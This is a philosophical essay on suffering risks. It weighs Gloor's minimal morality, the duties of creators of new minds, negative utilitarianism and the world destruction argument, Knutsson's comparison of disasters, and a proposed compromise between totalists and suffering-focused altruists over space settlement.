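Someone who wants to devote her career to suffering risks can't base that choice on minimal morality alone. DiGiovanni sets out what else she would have to believe:

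- Altruists should focus on the long-term future, because most of those they could help will live then and because people today can predictably make that future better.
- Reducing intense suffering should be among their top priorities.
- The best way to reduce it is to prevent the worst plausible outcomes.

Minimal morality gives some support to the claim about intense suffering but hardly any to the others. The claim about the worst outcomes depends mostly on facts, such as how likely those outcomes are. Suppose a typical future would contain 1 unit of suffering and a worst-case future 1,000. If the worst case has a 1% chance, turning it into a typical future would prevent about 10 units in expectation, while removing all suffering from typical futures would prevent about 1. If the chance is only 0.01%, the first figure falls to about 0.1, and someone choosing between the two tasks should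 work on ordinary suffering if both are equally difficult.

She also needs her ambitious morality to judge how important this work is compared with other ways of doing good. A person-affecting altruist could fully accept the duty towards possible people and still spend her life curing diseases. Someone who wants to create a flourishing future might agree that suffering risks are terrible but consider other work more valuable. Gloor once guessed, with many caveats, that people would have to care roughly a hundred times as much about preventing extreme suffering as about creating extreme happiness for suffering risks to be their main priority. Most people who accept minimal morality have no such ratio in mind.

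DiGiovanni thinks moral uncertainty may help justify work on suffering risks. This work might not be the best option on most moral views, but it could still be the best choice for someone unsure which view is right, because it is worthwhile on nearly all of them. This reason applies to people who already want to do a great deal of good and are choosing between causes.

Minimal morality can justify spending a large budget on suffering risks more easily than it can justify devoting a career to them. A company that creates digital workers must pay to find out whether they suffer, just as parents must pay to feed their child. This may be expensive, but the company can avoid the expense by not creating the workers. A charitable foundation that doesn't build minds has no comparable obligation.

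Public money could also fund this research. If 200 million taxpayers each contributed a dollar a year, researchers would have $200 million a year, and none of the taxpayers would notice the sacrifice. But they could just as easily spare a dollar for work on pandemics or asteroids, so a government would need a further reason to spend it on suffering risks.

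## What does the duty require when preventing suffering conflicts with survival or a flourishing future?

A government could avoid much of the expense of research on suffering risks by banning the settlement of other planets, since an uninhabited planet would have no one to complain about life there. By the same reasoning, people on Earth could prevent all future complaints by having no more children. If the duty to avoid complaints rules out having children, it forbids far more than its supporters want.

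Suppose that a settlement on another planet would have 10 billion inhabitants. Nearly all of them would be glad to be alive, but the founders have good evidence that 0.1% would regret having been born. They should therefore expect

10,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000,000

people with a complaint. One of Gloor's sample complaints is that creators shouldn't make minds that regret being born. The founders can't claim that they could not have foreseen it, even though they don't know which settlers will be unlucky.

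Improving the settlement reduces the number of people with complaints only in proportion to the fall in the complaint rate. If a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, as one estimate suggests, a rate of one in a billion would still leave 10¹⁶ of them with complaints, more than a million for every person alive today. At the original rate of 0.1%, the founders could expect less than one complaint only if they kept the settlement below 1,000 people.

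Ordinary parents are in a similar position. They have roughly 130 million children a year, and if 0.1% of those children come to regret being born, 130,000 of the children born this year will have a complaint against their parents. Nobody knows the true rate, but it is surely above zero.

Gloor excuses parents whose children are "happy in expectation", but the founders can say that each settler's prospects were just as good, so the same excuse seems to cover them. One difference is that not having children would be a great sacrifice for many people, and Gloor lets people frustrate others' interests when avoiding it would be quite demanding. A company that wants to fill a planet with digital workers has much less to lose. But this only explains why the duty would be hard on parents, and it doesn't answer the complaint of a child whose whole life is a heavier burden than childlessness would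 have been for the parents.

### Two readings of the exception clause

Gloor's exception clause is the obvious way to resolve this conflict. It excuses a creator who followed a defensible view of what is best for possible people. Most founders could cite such a view, but it is hard to say how much the clause excuses.

On a broad reading, the duty permits an act if any defensible view approves of it, and totalism counts as one. If a happy life contains 50 units of well-being and a life of torment −100, as before, a totalist approves of any new settlement in which less than a third of the people are tormented. In a settlement of 10 billion, she could accept more than three billion tormented lives. Gloor supports something like this reading in a reply to one of his readers, where he says that people may do many things that are not best on either totalist or anti-natalist grounds, as long as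 they don't do something that is bad on both. Any act that totalists approve of meets that condition.

This greatly weakens the case against suffering risks. Sotala and Gloor worry, among other things, about futures in which a small fraction of an enormous population suffers terribly while the rest flourish. If the clause excuses anyone who creates such a future for the sake of the happy majority, minimal morality gives a totalist no new reason to avoid it.

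The clause can also be read more narrowly. Gloor's only example of it is a totalist who creates many slightly happy people instead of a few very happy ones, and the slightly happy people don't regret their lives. Perhaps the clause excuses creators for not providing better lives, but never for creating lives of regret or constant misery. The ten million complaints would then remain valid, and so would the 130,000 complaints against this year's parents. Anti-natalists might welcome that result, but nearly everyone else would reject the duty, which was supposed to be attractive mainly because it is uncontroversial.

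### Safeguards and acceptable risks

Gloor doesn't develop a reading between these two, but there are at least two ways to construct one.

The first is to excuse creators only if they have taken reasonable safeguards. The founders would have to find out why some people regret being born, correct what they could, and make sure that suffering settlers could get help or leave. A totalist could often accept this by her own standards. Suppose that a year's delay would lower the rate of regret from 0.1% to 0.01% in every generation. Nine million people per generation would then have happy lives instead of miserable ones, a gain of 150 units each, or 1.35 billion units. If people live for 80 years, the year's delay would lose about 6.25 billion units, so the total gain would exceed the loss after five generations.

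But even with safeguards, a million people in each generation still regret being born. The founders could tell them that the settlement was planned as carefully as anyone could reasonably expect. That would answer a charge of negligence, but not the objection that the founders shouldn't have taken the risk at all. A settlement with three billion tormented inhabitants might also pass the test of reasonable care if nobody knew how to do better.

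The second way is to permit only risks that the created people could accept. Each would have to agree before knowing how her own life would turn out. Suppose again that someone counts suffering k times as heavily as happiness, that she values never existing at zero, and that p is the chance of a miserable life. She would accept the risk if

50(1 − p) > 100kp

This holds for anyone whose k is below about 500 if the risk is 0.1%, but only below about 1.2 if the risk is 30%. The table applies each reading to three settlements, counting a regretted life as −100.

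| Reading | 0.1% regret, with safeguards | 0.1% regret, no safeguards | 30% tormented, and nobody could reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Narrow | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Safeguards | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Acceptable risk | Permitted if k is below about 500 | Permitted if k is below about 500 | Permitted only if k is below about 1.2 |

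Requiring both safeguards and an acceptable risk seems to work best. It allows careful parents and careful founders to go ahead, and it rules out the settlement with three billion victims for anyone who counts suffering at least moderately more than happiness. The settlement with 0.1% regret would also have 999 contented people for every unhappy one. Participants in the pilot study wanted far fewer, about a hundred on average, before they would create a world.

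Still, this reading needs a limit on k, and any limit will be too strict for some people and too lax for others. If creators may ignore the possible people who would refuse any risk of a bad life, they have to explain why that attitude counts for less than a willingness to take the risk. Regulators set limits like this for medicines without agreeing on a theory of value, but setting them still involves a judgement about value.

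### Killing people to prevent suffering

Minimal morality treats killing very differently from declining to create people, even though neither the dead nor people who never exist can suffer. Founders can only imagine what their settlers would want, whereas living people already have interests and goals, and most of them want to go on living. Gloor says that ambitious morality fills the gaps in minimal morality without overriding it, even for altruists who believe that far more is at stake for possible people than for anyone alive.

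Gloor's rule that choosing the lesser of several evils is always defensible seems to leave a loophole. Someone who cared only about suffering might think killing eight billion people painlessly was a lesser evil than letting their descendants create 10²³ tormented minds. To close the loophole, "lesser evil" must mean lesser by standards other people can share. Otherwise, a totalist could also defend killing everyone who stood in the way of a larger and happier population.

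People are allowed not to have children, so if everyone freely made that choice, humanity would die out without anyone being killed or breaking a duty to reproduce. Someone who secretly sterilised the population would also cause extinction without killing, but would do so by overriding what people wanted for their own lives.

Critics of negative utilitarianism often test it with an even more extreme case. In *The Pinprick Argument* (BLTC Research, 2005), the philosopher David Pearce considers a world where the only unpleasant experience life would ever contain is one pinprick. Strict negative utilitarians have to say it would be better if life had never arisen there.

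Pearce considers several replies that negative utilitarians could make. They could say that a pinprick hurts but doesn't amount to suffering. They would then have to say where suffering begins, and he doubts that the fate of the world should depend on an arbitrary line. They could also say that the example trivialises their view, because the real world contains agony so severe that it drives people to suicide. Pearce thinks this may be fair but doesn't make the theory coherent. Or they could accept the conclusion, though almost everybody else would regard it as a refutation of their view. He adds that classical utilitarians have a similar problem. If the world's pleasure and pain were exactly balanced, one more pinprick would make the total negative, and they would have to prefer destroying the world to letting it continue.

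For Gloor, minimal morality forbids anyone to destroy an existing paradise, and it arguably requires the anti-natalist to press the button that would create a new one. His reason is that living people want the paradise and a pinprick is a trivial harm. That reason wouldn't extend to the settlement with ten million regretful people. An anti-natalist would regard their suffering as an enormous harm, so she wouldn't be a jerk if she refused to help build it.

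He draws the same distinction for the repugnant conclusion, totalism's implication that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a population of wonderful lives. Nobody may turn an existing paradise into the larger population unless enough of the paradise's inhabitants agree. But if people are choosing which of the two to create in a distant galaxy, Gloor thinks minimal morality permits either.

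### Can suffering-focused views rule out killing by themselves?

Minimal morality constrains suffering-focused altruists independently of their ambitious morality. Some think they don't need this constraint because their own views already condemn killing people to prevent suffering.

Toby Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) repeats R. N. Smart's objection that negative utilitarianism would require destroying humanity, and adds that even violent means would cause little suffering compared with everyday life. Ord thinks most people want humanity to continue because they see something of positive value in it.

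Ajantaival (2023), in *Varieties of minimalist moral views*, replies that critics like Ord attack only one narrow combination of ideas. A minimalist axiology doesn't tell anyone how to act until she combines it with a theory of right action. She can combine it with several:

- A virtuous person would not sneak around murdering people, whatever she thought about the value of their lives.
- Someone who believes in rights and duties can hold that they forbid killing even when it would prevent more suffering.
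- People who agreed on rules for their society would not allow anyone to kill them for their own good.
- A caring person responds to what other people want from their lives, which is rarely just to avoid pain.

Ajantaival also replies that people who judge acts only by their consequences can count murder itself, or premature death and failed life projects, among the bad things to minimise. Those who count only suffering as bad can still favour strict rules against killing, because people who fear one another are more likely to end up in escalating conflicts that could cause astronomical suffering.

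A reader of the essay objected that someone with a strongly negative view of life could reinterpret all of these theories to fit that view. A killer might regard himself as merciful. If life contains nothing good, painlessly killing a sleeping person might not count as harming her, and people agreeing on rules for their society might plan to die together. Ajantaival answered that the reader was deriving every other moral principle from the aim of minimising suffering, whereas a person can object to violating rights for reasons that don't depend on what anyone experiences.

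That answer works for people who have such separate reasons, but their restraint then comes from outside their axiology, much as minimal morality has its own authority for Gloor. It works less well for pure consequentialists. Ajantaival recommends that they follow established rules in everyday life and calculate only in rare cases where the stakes are high or the rules might lead to very bad results. A button that could painlessly end all life would be such a case. If someone knew that the button would work and that the alternative was vast suffering, the usual warnings about fear and conflict would no longer give her a reason not to press it.

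*The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) gives another defense of negative utilitarianism, arguing that traditional, or classical, utilitarianism is just as dangerous. That theory implies it would be right to kill everyone painlessly if happier beings replaced them. Knutsson points out that it can require killing even where negative utilitarianism forbids it. Suppose the present population would experience 400 units of happiness and 100 of suffering in the future, and its replacements would experience 1,000 and 200. Happiness minus suffering would rise from 300 to 800, so a traditional utilitarian should kill everyone, but a negative utilitarian should not, because suffering would double.

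Philosophers seldom discuss this replacement argument but often repeat the world destruction argument, and Knutsson concludes that they have no good reason to treat only the second as decisive. His argument only compares the two theories, so it doesn't make either conclusion acceptable. Minimal morality protects living people from both kinds of utilitarian for the same reason.

### Knutsson's comparison of disasters

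Most people who worry about suffering risks will have to decide whether to support measures that help humanity survive but may also make astronomical suffering more likely, not whether to end the world. In his 2025 paper, Knutsson compares four things that people call risks or disasters and asks what someone would have to risk or give up to prevent each one. He relies on the ethics of risk, including his argument about pure benefits, rather than on a complete moral theory.

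| Purported disaster | Does Knutsson think it is bad? | What preventing it may risk or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Personal disasters, such as severe illness | Yes | Often very little |
| Positive value that nobody creates | No | Severe suffering among new beings |
| Extinction | Yes, because of the deaths and suffering involved | Suffering among future generations |
| Astronomical suffering | Yes, because it consists of vast numbers of personal disasters | Mainly time and money that could do good elsewhere |

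*Personal disasters* are disasters for one individual. Knutsson uses them as a standard of comparison, because anyone who works on something else could have been helping people who are already badly off. Measures against them are often safe if the person would exist anyway. For instance, curing an older man's chronic joint pain is unlikely to change the distant future. Saving lives is a little more complicated, since the survivors may harm others or have descendants who suffer.

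Knutsson does not consider *uncreated value* a disaster, and he sees nothing bad about a lifeless planet staying lifeless. He would see no great moral problem with creating a happy community if everyone consented and there were no risks or other downsides. But real attempts to fill space with happy beings would take resources from people who need help now and would expose others to severe suffering. Knutsson compares sacrificing people for impersonal goods, such as scientific progress or the glory of a civilisation, to accepting misery and death for the glory of a nation. He also warns that people may support a grand future partly because it fascinates them or gives their own lives meaning, so that they benefit from a risk that others bear.

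According to Knutsson, extinction raises few concerns of its own. The deaths of billions of people would be billions of personal disasters. People who regret the happy lives that would never follow are concerned about uncreated value. Someone might also mourn the loss of the human species or its culture, but would have to say how much suffering is worth risking to preserve them. Knutsson sees something selfish in a group that ensures its own survival even though this puts its descendants in greater danger.

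*Astronomical suffering* differs from other personal disasters in its scale and perhaps its intensity. Reducing the risk of it doesn't usually expose anyone to harm for a pure benefit, so Knutsson expects critics to object mainly that people could use the same resources for something more important.

He concludes that people who want to prevent extinction or create a flourishing future should generally use only measures that also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least don't increase it. Such measures would include preventing major wars, improving political institutions and designing some kinds of AI safety mechanism. He also suggests helping the victims of wars of aggression in ways that make them better able to defend themselves, which relieves suffering now and may discourage later wars. He thinks some character traits would help too, including compassion, caution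 and the ability to be content with an uninhabited planet.

Most of these measures are easy to support, but those that do nothing except keep people alive are harder. *Pessimism about the Future* describes a hypothetical asteroid collision that would instantly destroy all sentient life on Earth and prevent it from evolving again. The collision would cut short some lives that would have gone well and others that would have gone badly, and it would prevent future lives of both kinds, so it is not obvious whether it would be bad overall.

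Suppose that humanity has a 10% chance of dying out, and that if it survives there is a 5% chance that it will cause astronomical suffering. The overall chance of such suffering is then

0.90 × 5% = 4.5%

A defence against asteroids that cut the risk of extinction to 9% would raise the chance of astronomical suffering to

0.91 × 5% = 4.55%

Taken literally, Knutsson's limit would rule out this defence unless it also made humanity slightly less dangerous. But he also says that people should treat deaths from extinction like any other involuntary deaths. By that standard, an asteroid that would kill eight billion people is a good reason to build a defence. He doesn't say exactly how to resolve the conflict, though his word "generally" allows for exceptions. Minimal morality gives a clearer answer, because people who are about to die have an obvious claim on anyone who could easily save them,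 while the danger to their descendants is remote and depends on what other people decide later.

### The loss of a good future

Totalists reject Knutsson's claim that uncreated value is no disaster. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that the difference in badness between a nuclear war that killed everyone and one that killed 99% of people is far greater than the difference between the latter and peace, because the survivors could rebuild and humanity could continue for a very long time. Knutsson regards extinction as a larger number of deaths, not as a separate moral concern.

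It is easy to see why a totalist agrees with Parfit. Suppose that the future could contain 10¹⁶ lives, with a 95% chance that all of them are happy and a 5% chance that all of them are tormented. Its expected value is

10¹⁶ × (0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 100) = 4.25 × 10¹⁷

People alive today can together expect about 2 × 10¹¹ more units of well-being, so losing the future would be about two million times as bad as losing the rest of their lives. A totalist would call losing the future a catastrophe even though it has no victims who could complain. She can also use Knutsson's argument about the downsides of precaution against him, because forgoing so much happiness to reduce a 5% risk is itself a very large loss.

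One of the Center for Reducing Suffering's *essays on suffering focused ethics* (2023) describes how a former classical utilitarian came to believe, and later stopped believing, that the absence of sentient life was tragic and that people should create a population as large and happy as possible. He thinks he believed this mainly because he wanted to be consistent with his sense that death is bad. But someone can consistently regard death as bad and an empty planet as neutral, if death is bad because it deprives a particular person of a life she wants.

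Minimal morality doesn't rely on a theory of value, so it can't settle whether an uncreated future is a tragedy, as the totalist holds, or no loss, as Knutsson holds. Knutsson's limit on risky measures could bind everyone only if it were based on what creators owe to the people who might suffer.

### What living people want

A person doesn't have to be a totalist to want humanity to survive. Many people hope for grandchildren, or care about a language, a religion or a scientific project that they expect to outlast them. Extinction would frustrate those hopes even if everyone now alive died of old age.

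Gloor bases his indirect reason for caring about future generations on wishes like these, so it applies even to those who think that merely possible people have no claim to exist. He recommends that supporters of longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, pay more attention to how much other people care about that future. On his account, it matters how many people care, how strongly they care, and how strongly they would care if they were better informed.

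He suspects that many people outside effective altruism care deeply about the distant future, though often not as a totalist does. If he is right, their wishes support humanity's survival much more strongly than they support filling the galaxy. Someone who wants her culture to continue may be satisfied with a few billion people on Earth, and has no particular reason to want 10²⁵ minds around every star. People's wishes also count against terrible futures, because hardly anyone wants their descendants to run a galaxy of slaves.

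The reason is only as strong as the wishes it is based on. If everyone lost interest in what happened after their deaths, nobody would owe it to anyone to keep humanity going. Many totalists will find this too weak, although Gloor thinks that all but the strongest forms of longtermism would still hold given plausible assumptions about what people care about.

### A compromise between moral views

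These wishes suggest a compromise. People who prioritize reducing suffering would help protect humanity from extinction, or at least not obstruct those who do. In return, totalists would accept delays and safeguards before anyone created vast numbers of new minds. The table scores three policies from each side's point of view, using invented numbers.

| Policy | Totalists | People who give priority to reducing suffering |
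|---|---|---|
| Settle space quickly | 100 | −100 |
| Settle space slowly, with safeguards | 90 | −10 |
| Never settle space | 0 | 0 |

If the two sides fought over the decision and each had an even chance of winning, totalists could expect a score of 50 and their opponents −50. Both would do better by settling slowly. Each side can reach this conclusion by judging the policies by its own standards, without comparing its scores with the other side's.

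Fairness supports the same policy when one side is strong enough to win. Totalists would give up little by accepting safeguards, and their opponents would gain much. An outright ban would deprive totalists of almost everything they hoped for, so their opponents can't demand it as a small concession. Even a strict negative utilitarian may have practical reasons to cooperate. BLTC Research's essay argues that most people will never accept negative utilitarianism, that plotting to end the world would only cause more suffering, and that negative utilitarians would achieve more by openly promoting happiness as well.

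Space settlement might not allow such a middle option. Safeguards could be useless, or a group that refused to wait could settle the best planets first. The scores also leave out everyone who doesn't yet exist. Totalists and their opponents can compromise with each other, but they can't waive the complaints of the people who would suffer in the slower settlement. Its founders would still have to show those people that they had taken proper safeguards and that the settlers could have accepted the remaining risk.
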